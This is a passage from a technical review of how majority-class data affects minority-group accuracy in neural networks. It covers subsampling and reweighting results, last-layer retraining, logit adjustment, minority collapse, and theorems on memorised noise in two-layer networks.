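These good results all came from subsampling groups. Subsampling classes averaged 69.6%, about four points below ordinary training. Idrissi and colleagues advise against it and suggest that it may leave too few examples from the worst group.

The deficit is less certain than the average suggests. On CelebA, class subsampling and ordinary training performed equally well. On MultiNLI, the classes are so nearly equal that class subsampling discards only about 300 of the 206,175 examples, so its deficit of 2.7 points must be due to chance in tuning or training. Other gaps of two or three points may also be due to chance.

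Most of the deficit comes from CivilComments, where class subsampling scored 51.2% and ordinary training scored 61.3%. This result is puzzling because group subsampling scored 71.8% with group sizes that are not very different. Class subsampling cuts the non-toxic comments to the number of toxic ones. This leaves about 19,000 non-toxic and 12,700 toxic comments that mention no identity, and about 11,600 non-toxic and 17,800 toxic comments that do. Group subsampling keeps 12,731 comments from each of these four groups.

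The two versions of CivilComments may explain the gap. Idrissi and colleagues mention the merged identities only when discussing group DRO training. If they used the separate identities to score the methods that ignore groups, those scores came from smaller and perhaps harder groups. Discarding data would then explain little of the gap.

People also usually balance classes to raise accuracy on the minority class as a whole, which worst-group accuracy does not measure. Class subsampling could make a network better at recognising blond people overall but no better at recognising blond men, the worst group, in which case worst-group accuracy would not improve.

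### Why ordinary training scores 85.5% in one paper and 63% in another

Chaudhuri and colleagues also compared ordinary training with balanced training on Waterbirds and CelebA, using the same network architecture. Their scores for ordinary training are far lower than those of Idrissi and colleagues.

| Dataset | Training | Idrissi and colleagues | Chaudhuri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Ordinary | 85.5 | 63 |
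| Waterbirds | Balanced by subsampling | 89.1 | 88 |
| CelebA | Ordinary | 79.7 | 36 |
| CelebA | Balanced by subsampling | 85.6 | 83 |

Tuning and model selection probably explain most of the difference. Chaudhuri and colleagues used one fixed setting, with ten passes through the data in batches of 128 and then a hundred passes to train a new last layer. Idrissi and colleagues searched 50 settings and used group labels to choose among them. For ordinary training on Waterbirds, they chose batches of four and about 257 passes. Choosing with group labels matters by itself, since ordinary training lost 15.6 points on average without it.

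The two papers' scores with balanced data differ by only one to three points, even though Chaudhuri and colleagues balanced the data only for the last layer and Idrissi and colleagues balanced it for the whole network. The apparent benefit of subsampling therefore depends mostly on how well the baseline is tuned. Subsampling beats an untuned network by 47 points on CelebA and 25 on Waterbirds, but it beats a tuned network by only 6 points on CelebA and 4 on Waterbirds.

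Both sets of results support the claim that majority data can harm the worst group, but they differ on how much harm remains after ordinary training is tuned for that group. This tuning requires group labels for the validation data, and anyone who has them can avoid most of the harm without discarding any data.

### Imbalanced classes without a planted shortcut

Chatterji and colleagues collected published results to show that subsampling usually comes within one to four points of the best method. Four of their six comparisons come from Idrissi and colleagues, and the only large gap among those four is nine points, on MultiNLI. The other two use imbalanced versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. Half of the classes have ten times as many training pictures as the rest, but the test set is balanced. Subsampling scores 84.6% on CIFAR-10, compared with 87.8%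 for the best method, and 53.1% on CIFAR-100, compared with 59.5%.

These gaps of three and six points are evidence about resampling rather than subsampling, because the method behind the lower figures discards no data. The figures come from *Learning Imbalanced Datasets with Label-Distribution-Aware Margin Loss* (Cao, Wei and colleagues, 2019), and the method draws from the whole training set but picks rare classes more often. Instead of the number of examples n in a class, it uses an "effective number", (1 − βⁿ)/(1 − β), which levels off as n grows.

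They do show how much better a method that keeps all the data can be. The winning method in Cao and colleagues' experiments has two parts. The first is a loss that asks the network to favour the correct class by a margin, which is larger for rare classes:

Δ_j = C / n_j^(1/4)

Here n_j is the number of training examples in class j, and C is a constant to tune. A class with a tenth as many examples gets a margin about 1.8 times as large. The second part delays reweighting until the learning rate drops late in training. Before then, every example counts equally.

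| Method, test error in % | CIFAR-10, 10 to 1 | CIFAR-10, 100 to 1 | CIFAR-100, 10 to 1 | CIFAR-100, 100 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 17.5 | 36.7 | 45.4 | 61.5 |
| Class-balanced resampling | 15.4 | 38.1 | 46.9 | 66.2 |
| Class-balanced reweighting | 16.2 | 38.1 | 47.5 | 78.7 |
| Margins with delayed reweighting | 12.2 | 23.1 | 40.5 | 54.6 |

Balancing the classes from the start did worse than ordinary training in three of the four settings. Cao and colleagues attribute this to the features the network learns. They trained new linear classifiers on features taken before the learning rate dropped, and the features from ordinary training were better than those from resampling or reweighting. Delaying the balancing lets the network learn from the unbalanced data first and adjust its decisions afterwards.

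Delayed reweighting also helps without the special margins. On iNaturalist 2018, which has 437,513 photographs spread very unevenly across 8,142 species, it cut the error of a network trained with the standard loss from 42.9% to 36.3%. Adding the margins lowered the error to 32.0%.

Cao and colleagues removed 90% of the negative film reviews from a training set and trained a network to tell negative reviews from positive ones. With ordinary training, the network misclassified 70.8% of new negative reviews and 2.9% of positive ones. Resampling reduced the error on negative reviews to 45.9%, reweighting to 42.1%, and the combined method to 30.8%. The combined method kept all the positive reviews and raised the error on them by only two percentage points. Much of the error on negative reviews under ordinary training was therefore avoidable with the same data.

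None of these comparisons includes subsampling, so they cannot show where it would rank. Buda and colleagues did include it in the tests that favoured oversampling. Sagawa and colleagues note that their results disagree with this earlier work, and stress that in their experiments the gap between subsampling and reweighting appears in overparameterised models.

Besides model size, spurious features may be another reason. CelebA and Waterbirds each have a spurious feature that is misleading for the minority groups, and balancing the groups removes its correlation with the label. Ordinary class imbalance need not involve one. In that case, the extra majority images may bias the network towards predicting the majority class, but they also help it learn useful features, and subsampling loses that benefit.

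### Retraining only the last layer

If majority data is good for learning features but bad for learning how to use them, it makes sense to balance the data only for the second step. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) do this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They train a network on all the data as usual, then freeze everything except the last layer, which turns the features into an answer. They subsample held-out data until the groups are equal in size, and fit a new last layer to it by logistic regression. They call the method deep feature reweighting, although it balances the data by subsampling.

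It works because the network has usually learned the core feature even when its predictions seem not to use it. Kirichenko and colleagues made versions of Waterbirds with different links between bird and background, trained a network on each, and tested it on normal pictures and on birds against plain grey.

| Training birds on their usual background | Worst-group accuracy, normal pictures | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
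|---|---|---|
| 50% (balanced) | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| 95% (as in the standard dataset) | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| 100% (no minority groups) | 38.4 | 94.0 |

A network that had never seen a waterbird on land misclassified most of one group when tested on normal pictures. When the backgrounds were removed, it recognised birds about as well as the network trained on balanced data. Training on the majority data had made it rely on the background, but had not stopped it learning to recognise birds.

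These networks began with features from ImageNet, which contains many birds, so pre-training might explain the result. To check, Kirichenko and colleagues trained smaller networks, reportedly without pre-training, on images with two halves. The top half, the spurious feature, shows a handwritten 0 or 1, which are easy to tell apart. The bottom half, the core feature, determines the label and shows something harder to distinguish, such as a coat or a dress. When the two halves agreed in every training image, the networks had a worst-group accuracy of 0% on images where the halves could disagree. A new last layer could still recover the core feature with high accuracy when the bottom half was a digit or an item of clothing.

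It did this less well when the bottom half was a car or a truck, the hardest of the three tasks. Once 1% of the training images broke the link, a new last layer came close to the best possible accuracy on all three. So a strong shortcut can damage the features a network learns, but in these tests that happened only when the core feature was hard to learn and the training data had no minority examples.

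Chaudhuri and colleagues used last-layer retraining to test how many features balancing needs in order to help. The last layer of their network normally receives 2,048 numbers for each picture. They reduced these to four using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the data varies most, and kept about 99% of the variation. They fitted a linear classifier to the four numbers, using either all the data or a balanced subset.

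Worst-group accuracy was 66% on Waterbirds and 40% on CelebA with all the data, and 89% and 83% with the balanced subsets. These gains were about as large as with the full 2,048 numbers. A linear boundary in four dimensions has far too few parameters to memorise thousands of pictures, so the harm in this last step does not require a last layer that memorises individual examples. The network may still have memorised some while learning the features.

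It is less clear whether learning features from all the data helps on these benchmarks. Chaudhuri and colleagues scored 88% on Waterbirds and 83% on CelebA by retraining the last layer. Idrissi and colleagues trained the whole network on only the balanced subset and scored slightly higher, at 89.1% and 85.6%. They also tuned much more thoroughly, so the comparison is rough, but it shows no sign that the discarded pictures help much, perhaps because the networks were pre-trained on ImageNet.

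Balanced data may be only part of the reason last-layer retraining works. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-Layer Retraining* starts from the finding that retraining improves worst-group accuracy even when the held-out data is an imbalanced subset of the training set. The paper's experiments did not support a proposed explanation based on neural collapse, the tendency of a class's examples to converge on a single point in the last layer's input late in training.

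Other versions of last-layer retraining need less information about groups. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* reports that retraining can work well with a handful of class labels, and needs group labels only to choose the final model. Instead of subsampling, Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, retrain the last layer with a loss that gives more weight to examples the original network predicts poorly, which tends to favour the minority groups. They report better results on several image and text benchmarks than competing methods that train without group labels.

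### Fine-tuning newer networks to completion

LaBonte and colleagues tested class balancing on newer pre-trained image networks, ConvNeXt-V2 and Swin Transformer, as well as on older image networks and BERT. They did not stop training early. On CelebA they trained for about three times the usual number of steps, until the training loss was close to zero.

In these long runs, class reweighting collapsed and ended up no better than training without balancing. Idrissi and colleagues also saw steep drops in performance when they used reweighting without early stopping. LaBonte and colleagues add that stopping at the right point seems to prevent the collapse, but finding that point may require group labels, which class balancing is meant to do without.

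They also contradict the advice against class subsampling. It hurt on Waterbirds because it shrank the already small group of landbirds over water, but it raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA, where the two non-blond groups are almost equal in size and cutting them does little damage. Idrissi and colleagues found no benefit on CelebA, perhaps because they had already tuned ordinary training to 79.7% worst-group accuracy, which left less room for class subsampling to improve it.

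LaBonte and colleagues describe a method called mixture balancing, which discards only some of the excess majority examples and makes up the remaining difference by drawing minority examples more often. CelebA has 5.7 non-blond photographs for every blond one. Cutting that ratio to two to one, for example, would leave 48,534 non-blond photographs, and training would use each blond photograph twice as often as each non-blond one instead of 5.7 times as often. This reduces the repetition that LaBonte and colleagues blame for the collapse, and still uses twice as much majority data as full subsampling.

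The mixture beat class subsampling and both kinds of class reweighting on Waterbirds and CivilComments. On CelebA it did not beat class subsampling, but it made the collapse considerably smaller. So on two of the three datasets, some of the majority data that full subsampling discards was useful, provided that balancing it did not require repeating minority examples too often.

LaBonte and colleagues found that even when classes were balanced, the features of minority groups varied more along their main direction than those of majority groups in the same class. They suggest that this difference contributes to the remaining gap in accuracy.

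Larger pre-trained models generally had better worst-group accuracy, but only with suitable class balancing. This suggests that increasing model size does not inevitably raise worst-group error. Sagawa and colleagues found that this error rose as they widened their reweighted networks, but fell as they widened networks trained on subsampled groups.

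## Explanations that need no memorised noise: decision thresholds, gradients and collapsing classes

Balancing often helps, but these comparisons do not explain why majority data does harm. The simplest explanation is that a classifier that minimises its average error should predict the common class more often, because that class is more often the right answer. This explanation requires neither memorisation nor a failure of training.

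### The best threshold moves with the class ratio

Suppose each example is a single number x. Majority examples follow a normal distribution with mean −1 and variance 1, and minority examples follow one with mean +1 and the same variance. The two distributions overlap, so every rule makes some mistakes. A given x is e^(2x) times as likely to come from a minority example as from a majority one. If there are R majority examples for every minority example, "minority" is the more probable label only when e^(2x) exceeds R, which means

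x > log(R) / 2

| Majority to minority | Best threshold | Minority error | Majority error | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 0 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 10 to 1 | 1.15 | 56.0% | 1.6% | 6.5% |
| 100 to 1 | 2.30 | 90.4% | 0.05% | 0.9% |

At 10 to 1, the threshold has moved past the minority's mean, so the classifier misclassifies more than half of the minority examples. Overfitting does not cause these errors, because the calculation uses the true distributions, as if the training set were infinite.

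In this example, therefore, a larger majority class lowers accuracy on the minority class if the classifier minimises average error. Subsampling would move the threshold back to zero and cut the minority error from 90% to 16%, but it would raise the majority error from almost nothing to 16%. Moving the threshold to zero by hand would change both errors by exactly the same amounts without discarding any data.

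The size of the effect depends on how much the classes overlap. With class means at −3 and +3, raising the majority-to-minority ratio from 1:1 to 100:1 increases the minority error only from 0.1% to 1.3%.

### Correcting the outputs by class frequency

A network with many classes has no single threshold to move, but it does produce a score for each class, called a logit, which it converts into a probability. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, correct these scores using the class frequencies. The probability of class y given input x is proportional to the class's share of the data multiplied by the probability of seeing x in that class. Dividing by the share leaves only the second factor, which does not depend on class sizes. On the logit scale, division becomes subtraction, so the adjusted classifier picks the class with the highest value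 of

f_y(x) − τ · log π_y

where f_y(x) is the logit, π_y is the class's share of the training data and τ is a scaling constant, normally 1. In the Gaussian example at 10 to 1, this moves the threshold from 1.15 back to 0. If the network's probabilities are accurate, the rule minimises the balanced error, which is the average of the error rates on the separate classes.

The correction can also go into the training loss. The network then has to score a minority example's true class above the majority class by an extra log(R), which is about 2.3 when the class ratio R is 10 to 1. Unlike a weight on the loss, this margin still matters when the network can fit every example.

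Menon and colleagues tested both versions on datasets whose classes range from common to rare. In the CIFAR sets, the largest class has 100 times as many training images as the smallest.

| Balanced error in % | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 27.2 | 61.6 | 53.1 | 38.7 |
| Adjusted after training, τ = 1 | 22.6 | 58.2 | 49.7 | 34.0 |
| Adjusted after training, best τ | 19.1 | 57.9 | 49.6 | 33.8 |
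| Adjusted in the loss, τ = 1 | 22.3 | 56.1 | 48.9 | 33.6 |

The two middle rows use the same trained networks as the first row, so on CIFAR-10, 8 of the 27 points of error came from how the network turned its scores into answers rather than from what it had learned. On the other datasets, the correction removes only about four or five points, and most of the error remains.

Some of the remainder may be due to imperfect correction. *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) points out that the correction needs a network whose predicted probabilities match the frequencies in the training data. Menon and colleagues note that neural networks' probabilities often don't, which is why tuning τ helps. The correction also assumes that each class looks the same in training and test data. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) argues that a handful of training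 examples may represent a rare class too poorly for this to hold.

### Ruling out a shifted threshold

If minority error rises when majority examples are added, the decision threshold may have shifted while the network still separates the classes as well as before. Researchers can rule out a shifted threshold by using a measure that does not depend on the threshold, such as AUROC, by resetting the threshold on balanced validation data before each comparison, or by comparing minority errors at the same majority error.

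A shifted decision threshold alone can't explain Rolf and colleagues' skin lesion result, because adding the benign images lowered AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold. Chatterji and colleagues gave cats and dogs equal total weight, which at least reduces the advantage of predicting "cat".

The film reviews that Cao and colleagues used are a more mixed case. After ordinary training, the network misclassified most of the rare negative reviews but few of the positive ones, which is the pattern a shifted threshold produces. Their best method cut the error on negative reviews to 30.8%, with about 5% on positive ones. If the ordinarily trained network's scores for the two classes followed normal curves of equal width, moving its threshold until 5% of positive reviews were wrong would still leave about 62% of negative ones wrong. So the method probably also improved the network's ability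 to tell the reviews apart.

Spurious features make the correction harder. In the Waterbirds training set, landbirds outnumber waterbirds by 62 to 1 on land backgrounds, while waterbirds outnumber landbirds by almost 6 to 1 on water backgrounds. A classifier that minimises average error should therefore need much stronger evidence to predict "waterbird" on a land background than on a water background. Adjusting by overall class frequency cannot correct both, because the two backgrounds need shifts in opposite directions.

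The same reasoning casts some doubt on what the simulations by Sagawa and colleagues show about memorisation. With 90% of the examples in the majority groups, the rule that minimises average error under the true distributions would use a threshold of log(9)/2 on the average core feature. It would misclassify 54% of minority examples, which is almost exactly the worst-group error of the very large models.

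The match may be a coincidence, because these models gave minority examples more weight in the loss, which should have removed the benefit of relying on the attribute. However, the weighting probably had little effect once the models fitted every example. Even so, an error rate of 55% is not by itself evidence of memorised noise, since the rule with the lowest possible average error does about as badly on the minority.

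### The majority dominates the gradient early in training

The threshold calculation describes the network that training should eventually produce, but practitioners often stop earlier. Each training step moves the weights in the direction that lowers the average loss fastest, and that direction is a sum of contributions from all the examples. Suppose a two-class network starts by giving both classes a probability of one half on every example. Each majority example then pushes the network towards answering "majority" as hard as each minority example pushes it the other way, so at a ratio of 10 to 1 the majority's total push is ten times as strong.

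The network can therefore remove much of its loss by predicting the majority class for almost every example. The gradients from majority examples shrink as the network learns to classify them correctly, while those from misclassified minority examples stay large. The minority examples make up a large part of the summed gradient only after this happens.

Bachoc, Bolte and colleagues formalise this picture in theorems in *When majority rules, minority loses*. They split the average loss into L = L₁ + L₀, where L₁ is the majority's contribution and L₀ the minority's. They call a minimum of L₁ alone, which ignores the minority, a "stereotypical" predictor, and a minimum of L a "representative" one.

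They assume that wherever the slope of L₁ is below some value c, L₁ curves up or down by at least δ in every direction. The curvature of both L₀ and L₁ must change at a rate of at most M. The slope and curvature of L₀ must never exceed a number τ that is below c/2, δ/8 and δ²/(32M).

Under these conditions, every minimum of L is paired with exactly one minimum of L₁, at most 4τ/δ away. Bachoc and colleagues prove that a small step that lowers L also lowers L₁, unless the weights are within 2τ/δ of a point where the slope of L₁ is zero. Training can therefore start to give up accuracy on the majority to improve it on the minority only when it is close to such a point. The minority's loss may fall earlier if the same features help classify both groups.

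The curvature assumption fits overparameterised networks poorly, because their weights can usually change in many directions without affecting the training loss. Bachoc and colleagues argue that a small penalty on the weights removes these flat directions. But a small penalty gives a small δ, and the minority's contribution must then be even smaller.

For linear regression they get a more concrete bound. The distance between the two predictors is at most

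2Δ · (1 + distance between the majority-only and minority-only predictors)

where Δ is n₀ times the minority's largest variance in any direction, divided by n₁ times the majority's smallest (n₀ and n₁ are the group sizes). A minority that is small and varies little is thus the easiest to overlook.

They also bound the extra training needed. If training passes through the stereotypical predictor, reducing the remaining distance to a fraction ε takes at least log(1/ε)/ρ units of time, where ρ is the largest curvature of the full loss. Removing 99% of the distance therefore takes at least 4.6/ρ. The bound is weak because it applies to gradient descent towards any minimum and does not grow with the imbalance. A feature that matters only to the minority better illustrates the delay. If the minority makes up 1% of the data, the slope of the average loss along that feature is a hundredth of the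 slope of the minority's own average loss, so learning the feature takes about a hundred times more steps than it would on the minority alone.

Bachoc and colleagues cut one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes to between 50 and 4,000 images and kept 5,000 in each of the others. They measured how long the network took to reach 90% accuracy on the whole training set, and how much longer it took to reach 90% on the reduced class. The table gives the extra time as a percentage of the time for the whole set.

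| Network (parameters) | 50 images | 500 images | 1,500 images | 4,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 (0.5 million) | 450 | 275 | 166 | 0 |
| ResNet-18 (11 million) | 292 | 164 | 113 | 0 |
| ResNet-101 (42 million) | 145 | 90 | 64 | 0 |

With 50 images, ResNet-18 got almost none of them right for about 60 passes through the data. Larger networks generally caught up faster. On census records, where the minority was high-income women (3% of the data), the extra time was 416%.

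In another experiment, Bachoc and colleagues first trained a network on images of trucks alone, then added cars, which made up about 3% of the combined images, and continued training until the weights settled. This second stage took 469 passes but changed the weights by only 0.6% of their overall size. A network trained only on trucks can therefore have weights very close to those of one trained on both classes.

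The CIFAR-10 experiments shrink the minority class instead of enlarging the majority. Adding majority examples would also slow the minority's progress per step, but not necessarily per pass, because a pass through more data contains more steps. Adding them could therefore appear harmful in an experiment that fixes the number of steps but not in one that fixes the number of passes.

The accuracies are also measured on training data. A delay can explain why a network does poorly on the minority when training stops early, but not why the networks of Sagawa and colleagues fitted every minority example and still failed on new ones. Bachoc and colleagues recommend larger networks and longer training, which should help a network fit the minority but may not improve its accuracy on new examples. LaBonte and colleagues saw worst-group accuracy collapse in long runs with class reweighting.

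### When minority classes merge

Some of the loss in minority-class accuracy remains no matter how long training continues. Fang, He and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, predicted that a network stops distinguishing between its minority classes when the imbalance is large enough. They call this minority collapse.

Their model keeps only the last layer of the network, which has one vector w_k for each class k. The logit for class k is the dot product of w_k and the input's features h. The model treats the features of each training example as free variables, on the grounds that a large enough network could produce almost any features. Training the model means finding the vectors and features that minimise the average cross-entropy loss, subject to limits on their average squared lengths, which stand in for weight decay.

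If all classes are equally large, then in the solution all examples of a class share the same features, and the class vectors have equal lengths and point as far apart as possible. With ten classes, the cosine of the angle between any two class vectors is −1/9. Researchers call this arrangement neural collapse, and it appears in real networks trained for long enough on balanced data.

Suppose the majority classes have n_A examples each and the minority classes have n_B, with a ratio R = n_A/n_B. As R grows, the angles between the minority class vectors shrink, and at some finite ratio the vectors become identical. The network then gives every minority class the same probability, whatever the input. Separating the minority classes would reduce the average loss only slightly, so training uses the limited length to separate the majority classes instead.

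Fang and colleagues proved that the vectors merge as R tends to infinity, and found the finite threshold numerically. Hong and Ling (2023), in *Neural Collapse for Unconstrained Feature Model under Cross-entropy Loss with Imbalanced Data*, derived it exactly for a version with penalties in place of limits. With k_A majority classes and k_B minority classes, the minority classes merge once

R ≥ (1/k_A) · [1/(λ√n_B) − k_B]

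where λ is the geometric mean of the penalties on the class vectors and on the features.

They checked this by changing only the size of the majority. Using ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10, they kept five minority classes at 100 images each and increased the other five from 100 to 1,400 images each. With λ = 0.005, the formula predicts merging at R = 3, or 300 images per majority class, and the network's average predictions for the minority classes did merge at about that point. The formula also matched the results with three majority classes and seven minority ones, where it predicted a threshold of 433 images. The theory was less accurate for a second threshold, at which all ten classes merge. It predicted about 1,390 images, but the networks reached that point sooner.

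This is direct evidence that a larger majority class can lower accuracy on minority classes, but the harm depends on the penalty. With N total training examples, the formula amounts to Nλ ≥ √n_B. Adding majority examples raises N, which shrinks each minority example's share of the average loss while the penalty on its features stays the same. Reducing λ as N grows, so that Nλ stays constant, would prevent the merging without removing any data. Subsampling also prevents it by making N smaller.

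Hong and Ling also prove that, if Nλ stays constant, the effect of imbalance fades as all classes grow at a fixed ratio, and the arrangement slowly approaches the balanced one. If λ is fixed instead, the same formula implies that merging starts at a lower ratio when every class is larger.

With ordinary weight decay, merging can require extreme imbalance ratios. When Fang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with seven majority classes, the three minority vectors fully merged only at 5,000 to 1, or one image per minority class.

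Fang and colleagues also tested how the size of the majority classes affects accuracy on new images. They gave each minority class six images from FashionMNIST, a collection of clothing pictures, or five from CIFAR-10, and gave each majority class either the same number or 1,000 times as many. Accuracy on the minority classes fell when the majority classes were larger, to between 5.5% and 34.3% on FashionMNIST, depending on the network and the number of majority classes.

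Minority collapse can explain only part of the 5.5% accuracy. The test had three minority classes, so a network that recognised an image as belonging to one of them but could not tell which would be right about a third of the time. The network must therefore have assigned most minority images to majority classes, as Fang and colleagues also observed, and a shifted threshold would produce this result. Logit adjustment could correct the shift, but it could not separate merged classes, because minority classes of equal size receive the same correction and stay tied.

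Repeating the minority images raised minority accuracy in every FashionMNIST test, in one case from 20.3% to 57.2%. In the model, repeating each minority image w times has the same effect as having w times as many minority images. But repeating them 1,000 times, which would equalise the classes, was never the best choice for accuracy on new images.

Minority collapse cannot explain the results on CelebA or on cats and dogs, where the only minority class has no other to merge with. It also cannot occur in a network that fits every training example, because merged classes produce training errors. Explanations based on memorised majority noise or on extreme majority points apply specifically to such networks.

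### Neural collapse under imbalance since 2026

More recent work suggests that the distorted arrangement comes from how training averages the loss. In *Neural Collapse on Imbalanced Datasets and Open-Set Scenario*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) average the loss within each class and then across classes, which is the same as weighting each example by the inverse of its class size. They prove that the minimum of this loss has the regular, balanced arrangement whatever the class sizes, provided that every class has at least one example and all features and class vectors have length one. They do not prove this for logit adjustment.

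Minority classes can therefore be well separated without discarding any majority data, at least on the training set. Accuracy on new examples may still be poor. In Cao and colleagues' hardest CIFAR-100 test, reweighting by class did far worse than ordinary training.

Hwang, Hur and Kim (2026), in *Full Collapse Is Suboptimal*, question whether rare classes should have this arrangement. When classes are balanced, all the training examples of a class end up with the same features. Hwang and colleagues argue that if a class has only a few examples, giving them all the same features makes the network less reliable on new ones. In their model, spreading out the features of a class brings them closer to the decision boundary but reduces the error from a small sample. For classes below a certain number of examples, the best spread is greater than zero, and under a further condition it is larger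 for rarer classes.

The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that spreading out the features reduces sampling error, which is taken from earlier work on transfer learning rather than derived. The proposed training method had the best overall accuracy of the methods compared on four imbalanced image benchmarks, but it combines a new classifier, class-dependent margins and logit adjustment, so the result is not a clean test of the theory. The model also does not support the claim that a larger majority class harms the minority, because each class's risk depends on its own number of examples and adding majority examples leaves the minority's risk unchanged.

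## A theorem on two-layer networks: memorised majority noise outweighs memorised minority noise

A network that fits every minority example might still do worse on new minority examples when the majority class is larger. Slow learning and merged classes can't explain this, but Xu and Chen proposed an explanation in 2025 at ICML, a machine learning conference. They proved that a two-layer network can use the noise it memorises to classify atypical examples. They also argue that noise memorised from a large class can outweigh noise memorised from a small one.

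### Benign and harmful overfitting

A network that fits its training data perfectly may still do well on new data. Researchers call this benign overfitting, and they call it harmful overfitting when accuracy on new data suffers. Cao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks*, worked out when each occurs in a simple model of images. (The first author is not the Cao who devised the margin loss for rare classes.)

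Each input in their model has two patches. The first holds the feature, a fixed vector μ for one class and −μ for the other. The second holds random noise with the same distribution in both classes. The network can fit a training example by learning μ or by memorising the example's noise, but only learning μ helps with new examples. If the feature is strong enough given the number of training examples, gradient descent learns it and memorises almost none of the noise. If the feature is too weak, the network memorises the noise instead and still fits the training data, but its loss on new data stays above a fixed level.

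Kou, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks*, located the threshold for networks with the common ReLU activation, which passes positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. They used n training examples, flipped a fraction p of the labels at random, and gave the noise a standard deviation of σ in each of d dimensions. When n‖μ‖⁴ is large compared with σ⁴d, the error on new examples is at most

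p + exp(−n‖μ‖⁴ / (C σ⁴ d))

where ‖μ‖ is the length of μ and C is a constant. When n‖μ‖⁴ is small compared with σ⁴d, the error is at least p + 0.1. Doubling the feature's length therefore helps as much as having sixteen times the data.

Memorised noise can only do harm in these models, because one example's noise is unrelated to any other example's label. In real networks, memorising an example can also help. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) estimated how a network's predictions change when a single example is left out of training. They found that networks memorise outliers and mislabelled examples, but also examples that significantly improve accuracy on similar-looking test images.

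Their explanation is that real data has a long tail of rare subtypes. If a training set contains only one 7 written in a certain odd way, a network that doesn't memorise it will probably misread the next 7 written that way. Feldman and Zhang conclude that anything that limits memorisation will reduce accuracy more on under-represented subpopulations. Xu and Chen changed the noise so that memorisation could help in the theory too.

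### Noise with a different shape in each class

Their model has K classes. Each input from class y again has two patches, in random order. One holds the class's feature vector u_y, and the other holds the noise

ξ = A_y ζ

Here ζ is a list of d independent random numbers with mean zero and variance one, and A_y is a d × d matrix that stretches and mixes them. The noise has mean zero in every class, but its covariance, A_y A_yᵀ, differs between classes, so the directions in which the noise varies are a clue to an example's class. The feature vectors are at right angles to one another and to all the noise.

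The theorem measures the overlap between the noise of classes k and j by the Frobenius norm ‖A_kᵀA_j‖, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of A_kᵀA_j. The square of this norm is the average squared dot product between a random noise patch from class k and an independent one from class j.

Suppose cats have a variance of 9.9 in pose and 1 in colour, and dogs have the reverse. The squared overlap of cat noise with other cat noise is 9.9² + 1², or about 99. This is five times the squared overlap of cat noise with dog noise, which is 9.9 × 1 + 1 × 9.9 = 19.8. The ratio stays at five if the pattern repeats over many pairs of directions.

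The network has m neurons for each class, and each neuron has a weight vector w. The score for class k is

F_k(x) = (1/m) · Σ_r [σ(w_{k,r} · x₁) + σ(w_{k,r} · x₂)]

where the sum runs over the class's neurons, x₁ and x₂ are the two patches, and σ is now the ReLU function. The network predicts the class with the highest score. Its weights start as small random numbers, and gradient descent adjusts them to reduce the average cross-entropy loss over all the examples, with no reweighting.

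Xu and Chen call an example of a class atypical if, in the trained network, its noise makes the class's own neurons respond at least about L times as strongly as usual. With a larger L, only more extreme examples qualify.

### The three parts of the theorem

Let |S_k| denote the number of training examples in class k. The theorem assumes a wide network, very high-dimensional inputs and a small learning rate. Three things then hold with high probability after enough training.

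First, the training loss falls below any level chosen in advance.

Second, overfitting is benign in either of two situations. If the feature is strong enough, the error on all new examples of class k is at most

Σ_{j≠k} exp(−c₁ · |S_k|² ‖u_k‖⁴ / (|S_j| ‖A_kᵀA_j‖²))

Xu and Chen call the fraction in the exponent the signal-to-noise ratio. This bound applies only if the ratio is at least C₁ for every other class j. The second bound covers only the atypical examples of class k, whose error is at most

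Σ_{j≠k} exp(−c₂ · L² · Γ_{k,j}), where Γ_{k,j} = |S_k| ‖A_kᵀA_k‖² / (|S_j| ‖A_kᵀA_j‖²)

The noise correlation ratio, Γ, compares how strongly class k's noise resembles the noise in its own training examples with how strongly it resembles the noise in class j's, weighted by class sizes. This bound applies only if Γ is at least C₂ for every other class j.

Third, overfitting is harmful if the signal-to-noise ratio and the noise correlation ratio are both at most C₃ for some other class. The error on class k is then at least a positive constant c₃. The proof does not give values for the constants c₁ to c₃ and C₁ to C₃.

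If every class has the same noise and the same number of examples, Γ is 1 and the noise can't help. The feature bound then depends on the amount of data, the feature's length and the dimension in the same way as Kou and colleagues' result.

### Why class size enters as a square root

Each step of gradient descent changes a neuron's weights by adding or subtracting multiples of the training patches. Class k's neurons mainly add noise from class k's own examples. After training, the noise part of their weights is roughly

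a · (ξ₁ + ξ₂ + … ), summed over the |S_k| training examples of class k

where a is the average amount stored per example. The response to a new example with noise ξ is a times the sum of the dot products ξᵢ · ξ. Each dot product is as likely to be negative as positive, so most of the sum cancels. A sum of N such terms is typically √N times as large as one term, which gives

response of class k's neurons ≈ a · √|S_k| · ‖A_kᵀA_k‖

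Class j's neurons have stored noise from class j, and they also respond to the new example:

response of class j's neurons ≈ a · √|S_j| · ‖A_kᵀA_j‖

Dividing the first response by the second and squaring gives Γ. For an atypical example, the response of class k's neurons is L times as large as usual. The network makes a mistake if class j's response is even larger, which requires it to be more than about L√Γ times its own typical size. The chance that a random quantity of this kind is more than t times its typical size falls roughly as exp(−ct²), and setting t = L√Γ gives the bound for atypical examples.

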